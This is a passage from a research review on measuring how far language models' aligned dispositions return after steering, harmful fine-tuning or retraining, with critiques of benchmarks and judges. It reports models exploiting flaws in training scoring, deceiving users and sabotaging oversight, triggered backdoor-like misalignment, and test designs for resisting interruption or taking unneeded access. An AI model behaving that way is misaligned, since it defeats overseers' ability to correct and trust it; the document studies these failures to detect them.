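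A model sometimes corrects itself while researchers are still steering it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while boosting an unrelated feature, such as one for body positions during a question about probability. They set the boost so that the first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100. In 7.4 percent of its answers, Llama-3.3-70B broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and started again. The new attempt was better in 3.8 percent of all its answers. The four smaller models did this less than 1 percent of the time, and none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials without steering.

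This kind of recovery peaks at an intermediate steering strength. McKenzie and colleagues tested ten strengths and found the most successful restarts slightly below their standard one. Weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering got the model stuck repeating itself.

Much of the effect comes from the model reading its own words. When the researchers copied the off-topic openings into a fresh conversation without steering, the model restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent under steering. About 95 percent of those restarts succeeded, while only half did under steering. The model can therefore notice the problem without being able to detect the steering itself.

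McKenzie and colleagues rely more on the text that follows a restart. Under continued steering, text written after a natural correction scored 54.5 for relevance. The continuation scored 30.4 when they instead started the model with an on-topic passage of the same length, and 8.7 when they gave it no such passage. They infer that recent on-topic text explains only about half of the improvement. But they drew the natural corrections from 447 episodes in which the second attempt had already scored better than the first, and they did not select the other continuations for success, so some of the gap must come from selection. Generating new continuations after each correction would remove this bias.

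After fine-tuning on examples of self-correction, Llama-3.1-8B restarted more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed. A count of apologies and restarts can thus rise without any improvement in recovery.

### Doses measured in tokens

In a recursive loop, a model's output becomes part of its next input, so a conversation can drift even though the weights stay fixed. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) ran such loops for 30 steps, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, and inserted text partway through. The inserted text was 5 to 400 tokens long in the main experiments and up to 3,000 in loops that kept the whole conversation. He grouped the loops' outputs by similarity and checked whether a disturbed loop ended in the same group as a matching loop with no inserted text.

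With about 40 tokens inserted, half the pairs ended in different groups. But 35 percent of undisturbed pairs also did, because the model picks words at random. The inserted text therefore accounts for only about 15 percentage points at that dose, and its largest effect at any dose up to 400 tokens was about 32 points.

Lasting change required more text and depended on how much of the conversation the loops kept. When they kept only the last 12,000 characters, 36 percent of loops given 400 tokens of inserted text left their original group and were still outside it at the end. When they kept everything, about 50 percent did so at 400 tokens and 75 to 80 percent by 1,500. Much of the "recovery" in the first setup probably happened because the loops no longer kept the inserted text, similar to how a steered model recovers when the steering stops.

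Kaplanski also shows that the rule for updating the text can make a basin look weak. In loops that replaced the old text with the newest output, the inserted text became the next state, and almost every loop switched groups. When the model saw the insertion for one step but the loop didn't save it as the state, only 12 to 32 percent switched. His groups are based on text similarity, so a loop can change group without becoming less aligned. Distinguishing a temporary shift from a lasting one is still useful for AI agents that work over many steps. A test of such an agent should continue for several steps after the disturbance and include paired runs without the disturbance.

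### What would count as a disposition restoring itself

A disposition's return is better evidence of a pull within the model if the recovery data contain no examples of it. For refusals, this means searching the data and removing any that turn up, since even one in a thousand examples may matter. The perturbed copy should also improve more than a copy that starts from the same score but never had the disposition. The aligned rate should also rise above the pre-trained model's, because a return to that level could be elasticity. Neither Huang's experiments nor Glass's meet all three conditions.

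Even a return that met those conditions would show only that gradient descent on neutral data leads back to the disposition. Christiano's claim about corrigible agents requires the agent's own decisions to contribute to the return. Huang and colleagues and Glass and colleagues chose the recovery data themselves, and in Kaplanski's loops the model's outputs change the next prompt but not the weights. In the closest case, recursive self-distillation, training models on their own outputs led them away from refusal in most setups, but the models didn't choose which outputs to learn from.

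To study choice, researchers could show a perturbed model pairs of answers of equal length, one aligned and one not, and train it on the answers it picks. If it picks the aligned answer with probability q and behaves in an aligned way with probability s, training on its picks moves s toward q. The model therefore recovers only if it picks aligned answers more often than it behaves in an aligned way (q > s).

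A rule that doesn't favor either kind of answer can produce such a gap. Suppose the model writes three answers to each prompt and trains on the kind that at least two of them share. The chance that this is the aligned kind is

q = 3s² − 2s³

The model moves toward alignment at s = 0.6, where q is 0.648, and away from it at s = 0.4, where q is 0.352. The edge of this basin is at 50 percent. The rule treats both kinds of answer alike, so the direction depends on the model's state. The calculation applies to each prompt separately, so a model that always refuses on 60 percent of prompts and never refuses on the rest would not move, although its average is also 0.6.

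To show that the model's choices matter, researchers would need at least two comparison runs from the same perturbed copy. One would train on answers picked at random from the same pairs, and the other on answers picked by the zero-dose control. If the perturbed model's picks restore the disposition and random picks don't, its choices caused the recovery. The run with the control's picks would show how much better an undamaged model would have chosen.

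## Choosing the behavioral tests

The measured width of a basin depends on the test as well as the model. A basin can look too wide if the test score can't fall much, or too narrow if the judge scores gibberish as misbehavior.

### What a useful test needs

The control should score well away from both ends of the scale. If it scores near the top, a real loss may not show up in the scores, as may have happened in Kaplan's tests with reasoning on. Researchers can avoid this by trying out questions on the control and keeping those it answers as intended perhaps 70 to 90 percent of the time. Some questions will land in that range by luck, so researchers then have to measure the control again with fresh answers.

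In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts at a widely used set of eight misalignment questions, so its misalignment score started at the lowest possible value. Even after Nadaf fine-tuned copies of the model on code, three of the eight questions drew no misaligned answers from any copy, and one question dominated the results.

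Asking more questions helps more than collecting more answers to the same ones. In his main comparison, Nadaf collected 2,100 answers to 83 questions from copies trained on risky financial advice. The misaligned rate was 27.7 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 21.3 to 34.6. Independent answers would have given an interval from about 26 to 30, so the 2,100 answers were about as informative as 175 independent ones. He also averaged the answers to each question before averaging across questions. Otherwise, the eight standard questions, which he sampled more heavily, would have had 57 percent of the weight.

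Each disposition needs its own score. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a model trained to cheat on coding problems scored 0 percent on the main misalignment test but deceived users and sabotaged oversight more than before. Models fine-tuned on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and models fine-tuned on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism may also be worth testing, since their internal readings moved most in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) after fine-tuning on false data in four subjects.

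Researchers also need a capability test, so that they don't mistake a broken model for a misaligned or a safe one. *TamperBench* (2026), a suite for testing models after fine-tuning and other tampering, pairs its harm score with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. When the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10 percent, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding did too in 79 to 89 percent of cases. So one test can replace several when the damage is broad, but the figures don't show how often those other abilities fall while the MMLU-Pro score holds steady.

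### Damage that looks like harm

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) show how a loss of capability can be mistaken for a loss of safety. They used LoRA to fine-tune four small chat models (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) on five harmless data sets. These were Alpaca, school mathematics, science questions with worked answers, ARC (multiple-choice science questions answered with one letter) and BoolQ (reading questions answered true or false).

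After each of five passes through the data, the researchers gave the models 1,840 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, XSTest and two sets drawn from BeaverTails. Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier labeled each answer safe or unsafe. For the models trained on Alpaca, the researchers also used SORRY-Bench's own classifier, which labels whether an answer complies with the request.

Models trained on ARC or BoolQ often kept the one-word format when they answered the unsafe requests. One model, asked for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, replied only "FALSE". Llama Guard labeled that reply unsafe, along with many single-letter replies from an ARC-trained Qwen3-4B. ARC training seemed to raise the harmful rate from 27.0 to 48.7 percent for Qwen3-4B and from 6.8 to 35.8 percent for Qwen3-8B. These increases are not good evidence of lost safety, because a single-letter reply contains no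 harmful information.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured perplexity, which is how hard a text is for another model (here the small GPT-2) to predict, but did not report an overall share of incoherent answers. In Qwen3-4B, the harmful rate rose with perplexity. They recommend reporting perplexity next to every safety score. This is a useful warning but an incomplete check, because text that repeats one sentence is easy to predict and can have low perplexity without answering anything.

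The choice of benchmark could also reverse the conclusion. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B had a harmful rate well below the original model's on SORRY-Bench but above it on one of the BeaverTails sets. Changing the judge had a similar effect. In Llama-3.2-1B, the harmful rate often fell between the first and last pass while the compliance rate rose, so a researcher using only one of these judges could report either recovery or further loss from the same checkpoints, depending on the judge.

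Classifier errors can make a defense look better than it is. SafeLoRA projects some of the fine-tuning changes onto directions associated with safety training. In the ARC-trained Qwen3-4B, it cut the harmful rate from 48.7 percent to as low as 4.5 percent. But it also made the answers more coherent, so part of the 44-point drop probably came from Llama Guard having fewer one-letter answers to mislabel as harmful.

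### Damage that looks like safety

Nadaf's main experiment shows the opposite error. He had the unmodified Qwen model read the same text twice, once after an instruction that described the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the writer as careful. The difference in average activations therefore reflects the instruction. He used such pairs in medicine, finance, sports and code to extract up to four directions at each of three layers.

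He then added the main direction to the activations while the unmodified model answered questions. At a dose of 0.30, the added vector was 30 percent as long as a typical activation. As a control, he added a random vector of the same length. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

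| Dose | Misaligned | Coherent | Mean alignment score | Misaligned, random vector | Coherent, random vector | Mean alignment score, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 100% | 94.0 | 0.0% | 100% | 95.0 |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% | 90.9 | 0.0% | 100% | 95.2 |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% | 79.9 | 0.0% | 100% | 95.1 |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% | 61.5 | 0.0% | 100% | 94.8 |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98.1% | 38.8 | 0.0% | 100% | 94.7 |
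| 0.50 | 5.4% | 4.7% | 7.0 | 1.6% | 86.9% | 72.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.3 |

Up to a dose of 0.30, misalignment rose to 45.4 percent while nearly all answers stayed coherent, and the random vector caused none. At 0.50 the rate dropped to 5.4 percent, as if the model had become safer. In fact, it had almost stopped producing coherent answers, and 87 percent of the few that remained were misaligned. An incoherent answer can't count as misaligned but still counts toward the total, so the rate falls as the model breaks down. (The misaligned share can exceed the coherent share at this dose because Nadaf averages the first over questions and, apparently, the second over answers.)

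Leaving incoherent answers out of the total is only a partial solution. It raises the result from 5.4 percent to 87 percent, but the higher figure is based on about 33 of 700 answers, and the questions that a badly damaged model can still answer may not be typical. Nadaf avoided the problem by choosing 0.30 as the highest usable dose before the run and testing the trend only up to that dose.

Other researchers treat these answers differently. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* samples a new answer whenever one is incoherent. Dubiński and colleagues drop incoherent answers and any answer for which the judge returns "refusal" instead of a number. Suppose a copy gives 10 misaligned answers, 50 aligned ones and 40 refusals. Its misaligned rate is 10 percent with the refusals included and 17 percent without them. A copy that starts refusing more often could therefore look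 more misaligned.

Even the cutoff for coherence varies. An answer that scores exactly 50 counts in Nadaf's study, but not in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) or in most of the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, who raise the cutoff to 99 in some others. The judges' instructions also differ. *Semantic Containment* requires text to be clear, relevant and well structured, while a completely incorrect answer can score 100 under the coherence prompt used by Rao and colleagues. A model could lose much of its knowledge and still pass that filter, so a coherence filter can't replace a capability test.

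The safest practice is to report the percentages of aligned, misaligned and incoherent responses at every dose, and to list refusals separately where refusing is not the intended behavior. Researchers should also set a minimum percentage of coherent responses in advance. If a copy of the model falls below it, they can call the copy broken without claiming that the disposition held or collapsed.

### Removing the direction during and after training

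Nadaf also fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while removing the directions from its activations at every step. He then tested the finished model with the removal turned off. None of its 2,100 answers was misaligned, compared with 27.7 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. When he removed an equal number of random directions instead, the rate was 27.5 percent.

The result is harder to interpret than it looks, because the model also failed to learn the risky financial advice. It gave such advice in 90 percent of answers after ordinary fine-tuning and in none with the directions removed. Both measurements use the same alignment score, so anything that raises this score everywhere would produce both results. Nadaf did not test the copy's general abilities, and he acknowledges that it may have lost the ability to represent a character at all. The random control is also imperfect because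 it matches the number of directions but not how strongly the model normally uses them.

Removing the directions was much less effective on a model that was already misaligned. When Nadaf removed them while such a model was answering, its misalignment rate fell from 27.9 to 17.7 percent, whereas removing random directions left it at 28.2 percent. He also edited the weights after training, but the edited model became misaligned again at the same injected dose as the unedited one, so a low score after an edit didn't mean the tendency was gone.

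These results come from one model, and the random comparison used only one draw of directions. Still, the injection experiment is good evidence that the direction matters, because a random vector of the same length had no effect at the usable doses.

### Labels, grades, likelihoods and internal readings

A yes-or-no label is easy to check against the answer and close to what users experience, but it discards information and can make a gradual change look abrupt. Nadaf's judge gave only ten different alignment scores, all multiples of five. More than four-fifths of the answers from the misaligned copies scored either 20 or 30. Since only scores below 30 counted as misaligned, most of these answers' labels depended on a difference of ten points.

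A graded score can distinguish a vague answer from a usable one. *TamperBench* uses StrongREJECT, which gives each answer a score from 0 to 1 based on how fully it complies, how specific it is and how convincing it is. However, an average of 0.3 could mean that a model complies fully with a few requests or partly with many. Graded scores also need a coherence check, because nonsense can look like severe misalignment. At a dose of 0.75, Nadaf's random vector left no coherent answers and lowered the mean alignment score to 21.

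Likelihoods can show changes before any answer changes. For each question in a set of 75, Nadaf paired misaligned answers with aligned ones of similar length and computed

gap = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

The gap can be measured even for a model that never gives a misaligned answer when sampled. Its weakness is that harmless training also changes it. Fine-tuning on insecure code raised the average gap by 39.5, and the same code presented as teaching material raised it by 35.0.

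A second comparison showed the same problem more strongly. Training on bad data from four subjects raised the log-probability of the misaligned answers by 128.2, and training on harmless data of the same size and variety raised it by 115.2, almost 90 percent as much. But the judge rated 26.9 percent of answers misaligned after the bad data and only 1.0 percent after the harmless data. A likelihood score is useful only as a difference from the zero-dose control, and even then it measures the probability of particular sentences that the model might never write.

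Internal readings don't depend on the model's choice of words. Persona vectors are trait directions built from contrasting instructions, like those Kaplan used. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes research in which such vectors predicted the personality changes caused by narrow fine-tuning. An internal reading can also detect a problem that the chosen test misses, as OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature did in the model that cheated on coding problems.

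Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) introduced a more general measure in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three models play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. Their axis runs from the average role to the model's ordinary assistant behavior. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the assistant end and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. The axis doesn't require a list of expected misbehaviors, but it measures distance from the assistant's usual character rather than harm. A model could move far along it by playing a harmless ghost, and might hardly move when giving bad medical advice in a consultant's calm voice.

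Readings for different traits also overlap. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for nervousness and carelessness correlate at 0.601, so a rise in one may partly reflect the other. More fundamentally, a normal internal reading can't establish that a disposition has recovered. In Nadaf's removal experiment, any reading along the removed directions at those layers was zero, but the model still gave misaligned answers 17.7 percent of the time.

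The aligned rate should remain the main result when measuring width, because it measures behavior. Likelihoods and internal readings are most useful for explaining why two copies with the same rate might respond differently to the next perturbation.

### Testing limited ambition

A model with limited ambition uses only what its task needs, stops when the task is done and lets people interrupt it. Asking a model to describe its own character measures this poorly. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) put simulated personas through life events and compared changes in their personality questionnaires with changes in their decisions in specific scenarios. Across eight models, the correlations between the two ranged from 0.003 to 0.105. *Measure what Matters* (2025) also finds that scenario tests predict benchmark performance better than self-reports do.

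The table gives invented examples of scenarios, with cases in which an apparent failure would be the right response.

| Disposition | In conversation | In a task with tools | When the apparent failure is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining unneeded resources | An operator offers administrator rights to a model that answers questions about opening hours | The model has to rename 40 files, and the folder also contains an administrator password | The task can't succeed without the extra access |
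| Stopping when done | The model has finished a report, and the operator asks what it wants to do with six spare hours | The model repairs one failing software test and has 50 actions left | The extra actions check the repair or delete temporary files |
| Accepting interruption | The operator plans to replace the model tonight and asks whether it agrees | A stop message arrives after the fourth of ten files | Stopping would corrupt data, or the sender has no authority |

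Better wording removes most of the ambiguity. In the resource test, researchers can state in the prompt that the model's current access is enough. In the stopping test, they can specify that the job ends when the software test passes. They can then count only later actions that change something unrelated to the repair. The conversational version needs more care, because a model that suggests useful work when asked for ideas has not overreached. It is clearer to ask whether the model would start new projects without approval.

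An interruption test should use a task that is safe to stop at any point and a message that clearly comes from the operator. Researchers also have to decide how to score objections. Kaplan's oversight test counts only unconditional acceptance as aligned. A model that stops at once but warns that six files still have their old names has accepted the interruption, while a model that agrees to stop only after renaming them has not. The scoring instructions should include both examples.

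At least two people should label the right answer to every question before testing any model on it, and rewrite the questions they disagree on. Even a simple classification can be uncertain. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues checked 100 prompts that GPT-4o had sorted into innocuous, dual-use and harmful, they agreed with it on 78 percent. They call the harmful prompts they selected unambiguous, but the 78 percent covers all three categories together, so it doesn't establish that.

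Every test of restraint also needs a counterpart where restraint is wrong. If the question about the opening-hours model is paired with one about a model that needs the extra access to do its job, a copy that turns down everything scores 100 percent on the first and zero on the second. XSTest applies this idea to refusals, with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only its 200 unsafe prompts, which can't detect excessive refusal.

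In tasks with tools, a log records what the model did, so a simple program can check whether it opened the password file or kept working after the stop message. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for long coding sessions, uses a judge to score the model's answers to probe questions and a separate check, without a judge, to record whether the model still follows a simple rule about output format. If the two measures change together, a quirk of the judge is a less likely explanation.

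A damaged agent can pass these tests through incompetence, since a model that can't open the folder will never use the password in it. Suppose the control completes 95 of 100 tasks and takes unneeded resources in 10 of those, while a perturbed copy completes only 40 and takes unneeded resources in 5. Overreach falls from 10 to 5 percent of all tasks but rises from 10.5 to 12.5 percent of completed tasks. Researchers should report how many tasks each copy completed within its limits, completed by overreaching, and failed to complete. They should also add easier tasks that damaged copies can still finish, and record overreach in failed tasks, since a model can take the password and still fail to rename the files.

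## Changes that standard tests miss or that appear later

A model can pass well-designed tests and still differ from its control in a way that matters. Its behavior may have changed only in contexts that the tests leave out, and testing in more contexts can expose this. Its internal state may also have changed while its answers stayed the same, which internal measurements can detect. In other cases, the model loses a trained disposition only after further training, so researchers have to do that training to find the loss.

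### Misalignment that needs a cue

Dubiński and colleagues call misalignment conditional if it appears only when a prompt shares features with the harmful training data. In their recipe experiment, only the fish dishes contained poison. They asked each test question in a plain version and a version about the sea. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, and never to one bored on a road trip. Its score on TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test, matched the original model's, so that test did not detect the misalignment.

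The effect was much larger in models trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary chat. The cue was a system prompt with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, no cue | GPT-4o, coding cue | GPT-4.1, no cue | GPT-4.1, coding cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

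This greatly changes the measured width. Suppose the margin is a 5-point rise in misaligned answers, and the control, like the original GPT-4o, gives almost none. The static width is then at least 90 percent insecure code without the cue and less than 20 percent with it.

The evidence is weaker for models retrained on benign data, which is the case closest to recovery. After 10,000 chat examples, the code-trained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time with the coding cue and about a tenth as often without it. Dubiński and colleagues sampled about 2,400 answers per condition, so these rates amount to roughly ten misaligned answers with the cue and one without it. Retraining had also removed nearly all the conditional misalignment, and the model would count as restored under any ordinary margin. Whether the remainder matters depends on how harmful a single answer could be.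 At a rate of 0.41 percent, researchers need to sample about 730 answers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one that is misaligned.

Researchers also have to guess the right cue. Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction to harmful training data that makes the bad behavior seem requested, then leave it out when people use the model. They trained GPT-4.1 on data that teach it to answer as Hitler when a prompt asks for a certain format, and added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When asked its name in that format, the model almost never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, but almost always did with it. Models trained without the instruction claimed to be Hitler 31 percent of the time. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the persona back. A cue's effect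 can also differ between copies of a model that vary only in training seed. An instruction to be funny when roleplaying had no effect on some copies and produced the persona 90 percent of the time in others.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to create a cleaner boundary with an invented token. They trained Nemotron 3 Super, an open model with 120 billion weights, on documents about AI systems that behave unsafely in a special mode, marked by this token, and normally outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on risky financial, medical and sports advice, with system prompts that placed it in the special mode, and tested it with prompts that did not contain the token.

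| System prompt | Risky advice | Misalignment on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 21% | 17% |
| "in sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| "in simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| "in quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, all four prompts gave the same rates, 0 and 2 percent, so the words alone did not cause the misbehavior. A model fine-tuned on the same advice without the special preparation scored 49 and 41 percent, so the word "quarantine" undid almost all of the protection. The learned boundary may not be responsible, however, because a phrase such as "sandbox mode" might increase misbehavior in any model trained on risky advice. Giving the unprotected model the same cues would show whether it does.

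Even harmless data can cause damage this narrow. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned four models on aligned examples from several subjects. Misalignment rose mainly on the test that matched the training subject, and broad benchmarks showed no considerable increase. A zero-dose control may therefore also be misaligned in ways that broad benchmarks miss, which is a reason to run the cued tests on the original model as well.

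### Repaired in chat but not in agent tasks

The context can also be the type of task. Dubiński and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on models that had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of their training tasks and had become misaligned more broadly. The researchers then safety-trained the models with reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat-like prompts. Misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of the earlier misalignment remained on tests in which the model acts as an agent, including realistic sessions with the coding tool Claude Code.

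The recovery fraction was therefore 1 in chat but as low as 0.3 in some agent tasks. The 70 percent is the worst case, not an average. The result still matters for recovery experiments because the training pipeline was realistic and nobody had planted a trigger. The safety training resembled the chat tests, so good scores on those tests mainly showed that the training had worked on prompts similar to its own.

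Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning has two effects, a general shift in behavior and a set of habits tied to features of the training data. Benign training could reverse the shift without removing the habits. They cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who deliberately trained models to misbehave in response to a trigger and found that the behavior could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training.

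### Testing across contexts

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) provides a good template for such tests. It evaluates every copy with no system prompt and with the training system prompt, then adds paraphrases, generic system prompts and indirect requests for a persona. A recovery experiment can add agent tasks and tests with reasoning turned off, which can reveal drift that doesn't show when the model reasons.

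The best source of cues is the perturbation data. Researchers can list its subjects, formats, system prompts and typical phrases, and write each test question in a plain version and a version with one of these features. A cue may also make a healthy model behave worse, so the useful number is the extra effect in the perturbed copy:

extra effect = (cued rate − plain rate) in the copy − (cued rate − plain rate) in the control

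Suppose a coding cue raises the rate of misaligned answers from 1 to 9 percent in the recovered copy and from 1 to 3 percent in the control. The cue's extra effect in the recovered copy is then 6 percentage points. Researchers should report this effect separately for each context, because averaging over contexts can hide it. If only one in 20 test prompts contains the cue, the average extra effect is 0.3 points.

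This approach requires knowing what the harmful data looked like, which someone who downloads a model fine-tuned by another party usually doesn't know. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that anyone could search all possible triggers, and suggest broader default tests or tools that look for odd behavior based on the structure of the training data.

A model's self-reports are an unreliable guide to its behavior. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) compares self-reported and observed harmfulness in three sizes of GPT-4.1. After realignment, the smaller models rated themselves as less harmful, but their behavior remained more harmful than those ratings suggested.

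### Changes inside the model

A model's answers can stay the same while the process that produces them changes. For example, copies of a model with matching test scores can still carry traces of earlier training. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible case in Gemma 2 9B. Only one of the six fine-tuning methods the researchers tried made the model comply with harmful requests. They examined the effects of some of the methods with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show which token the model would favor if it stopped there.

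On a violent request, the deeper layers of the original model favored words of apology, and they still did after LoRA training. After direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, they favored weaker words such as "not" and "sure". The model still didn't give an unsafe answer. The change in words suggests that its refusals had become weaker, but the evidence is a single prompt.

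In a later experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave safety training to the Gemma copies that had resisted the harmful fine-tuning. With three of the six methods, the share of unsafe answers went up. Hidden damage from the harmful fine-tuning could explain this, but the safety training might have had the same effect on the original Gemma. Testing that would separate the two explanations.

Internal changes can also be irrelevant to the disposition. Rao and colleagues found that the path of the LoRA weights swung back and forth throughout training, and that the swings grew larger in later phases whether the model was becoming more aligned or less. Anyone who treated the swings as a sign of hidden misalignment would also have seen that sign during realignment.

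Researchers looking for a change of this kind should take the same internal reading from the recovered copies and the controls, using dozens of prompts and several training seeds. If the difference between the groups is clearly larger than the difference between seeds, it needs an explanation. Researchers can then test whether the reading predicts which copies lose the disposition first under a second perturbation. Until they establish that link to behavior, an unusual reading only justifies further tests.

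### What one more training step can do

Black-box tests use only a model's inputs and outputs. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no such test, however many questions it includes, can guarantee how a model will behave after one more step of training.

A model's answers depend only on the function its weights compute, but a training step also depends on how the weights compute it. For example, consider two models that each have two weights and output w₁w₂x. Both weights are 1 in model A, while those in model B are 10 and 0.1. Both models return x for every input, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them. Each is then trained for one step toward an output of 2 at x = 1, with a loss of half the squared error and a step size of 0.01. Model A's output rises from 1 to 1.02, and model B's rises to 2.00.

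Bakman and colleagues start with a list of forbidden question-and-answer pairs. They call a model aligned if it gives none of the forbidden answers, and robust if that remains true after one gradient step of any size on a given data set. They prove that for any list and any update data, even harmless data, an aligned model is not necessarily robust. For each aligned network, there can be another that gives identical answers before the step but a forbidden one after it. The number of forbidden answers that can stay hidden grows in proportion to the number of spare parameters.

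The proof assumes that the tester never sees the weights, that the network has more parameters than its behavior requires, and that the update is plain gradient descent rather than Adam, along with some mild technical conditions. Most importantly, it establishes only that fragile networks exist, not how common they are or whether ordinary training ever produces one. Its standard of robustness is also strict, because it includes steps so large that they would ruin most models.

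To check that such fragility is possible in language models, Bakman and colleagues trained fragile versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They gave the fragile and original models a single training step on 32 harmless examples. The table shows the percentage of safe answers to AdvBench's harmful requests. The last four columns show this percentage after a step on the Alpaca examples used to make the models fragile, on other Alpaca examples, on Dolly and on school mathematics.

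| Model | Before | Same Alpaca | Other Alpaca | Dolly | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 97.5 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.5 |
| Llama, fragile | 95.4 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 22.3 | 92.3 |
| Mistral, original | 85.2 | 80.9 | 85.1 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Mistral, fragile | 94.8 | 4.4 | 23.2 | 8.0 | 85.3 |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral looked safer than the original. A training step on mathematics data had little effect on either fragile model, so a researcher who tried only that data would have missed the problem. The fragility also depended on the step size. At a tenth of the standard step size, the method failed, and the resulting models either did poorly before the update or hardly changed after it.

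The unmodified models, which are the best evidence about ordinary ones, remained largely stable. Llama's score never fell by more than 0.2 points, and Mistral's largest loss was 6.6 points. Bakman and colleagues leave open whether such extreme fragility ever arises in normal training, but they suspect that milder forms do, such as a loss that appears only after many harmless updates. The fragile language models also did not answer exactly as the originals did, so sufficiently broad testing might have exposed them.

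In recovery experiments, a recovered copy and its control may therefore score equally but respond differently to the next fine-tune. The theorem doesn't rule out measuring that response directly by training a duplicate and then testing it, but this covers only the updates that researchers try.

### A second, smaller perturbation

In a second-perturbation test, researchers give the recovered copy and the never-perturbed control the same small dose and compare their losses. The control must already have gone through the zero-dose training and the recovery phase. The test changes the weights, so researchers should run it on duplicates.

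Suppose the recovered copy scores 89 percent and the control 90. After the second dose, the copy scores 74 and the control 84. The copy lost 15 points and the control 6, so the copy is more fragile by 9 points, which the earlier tests did not show. If both had lost 6, the recovery would look sound for that kind of dose.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) makes this type of comparison, though not after a recovery. It takes a model trained by reinforcement learning to show beneficial traits and a baseline from before that training, and fine-tunes both to give bad health advice. On a general misalignment test, the trained model's score fell by 0.08 and the baseline's by 0.36. The gap was smaller on a test of compliance with written rules of behavior, where the trained model's score fell by 0.16 and the baseline's by 0.27. Experiments that apply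 a second perturbation therefore also need more than one test to measure its effects.

The second dose has to be small, because a large one can push both copies to the bottom of the scale. In five rounds, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests and then realigned it. In later rounds, the model was slightly less unsafe after harmful training and slightly more unsafe after realignment than in earlier rounds. So the realignments became less complete, but the model did not seem to become easier to misalign. However, each harmful phase used up to 390 examples, and in their earlier tests the damage had leveled off before that. A more fragile model might have failed after 20 examples instead of 100 and still reached the same final score.

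Researchers can find a suitable dose by trying several on spare copies of the control and choosing one that lowers its score by perhaps 5 to 10 points. They should use new harmful examples, since a copy might relearn the old ones from memory. Examples from a different subject are even more informative. If a copy recovered from bad medical advice is also unusually sensitive to bad financial advice, the weakness is probably general.

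A second test should train the model on harmless data, because the fragile models that Bakman and colleagues studied failed after harmless updates. It needs several kinds of data, such as general instructions, mathematics and code. The number of steps and the learning rate should match what a later developer would plausibly use.

The second dose also needs the same care with format as the first. Mismatched answer lengths made the realigned models of Rao and colleagues look immune to further training on risky advice. Models trained in the reverse order, starting with safe advice, did become misaligned when first trained on risky advice. Without the later correction for length, these two results would have suggested that being misaligned once protects a model from becoming misaligned again.

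### Following up on a schedule

A disposition may survive the second perturbation and still fade during months of routine updates. To check for this, researchers continue ordinary fine-tuning after the recovery phase and test the recovered copy and the control at steps chosen in advance. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar follow-up on models that had not been through perturbation and recovery. The finished models received further training on multiple-choice questions and Python code, with tests at intervals, and their misalignment stayed at about its earlier level. This is some evidence that ordinary models don't relapse easily, at least with data of that kind.

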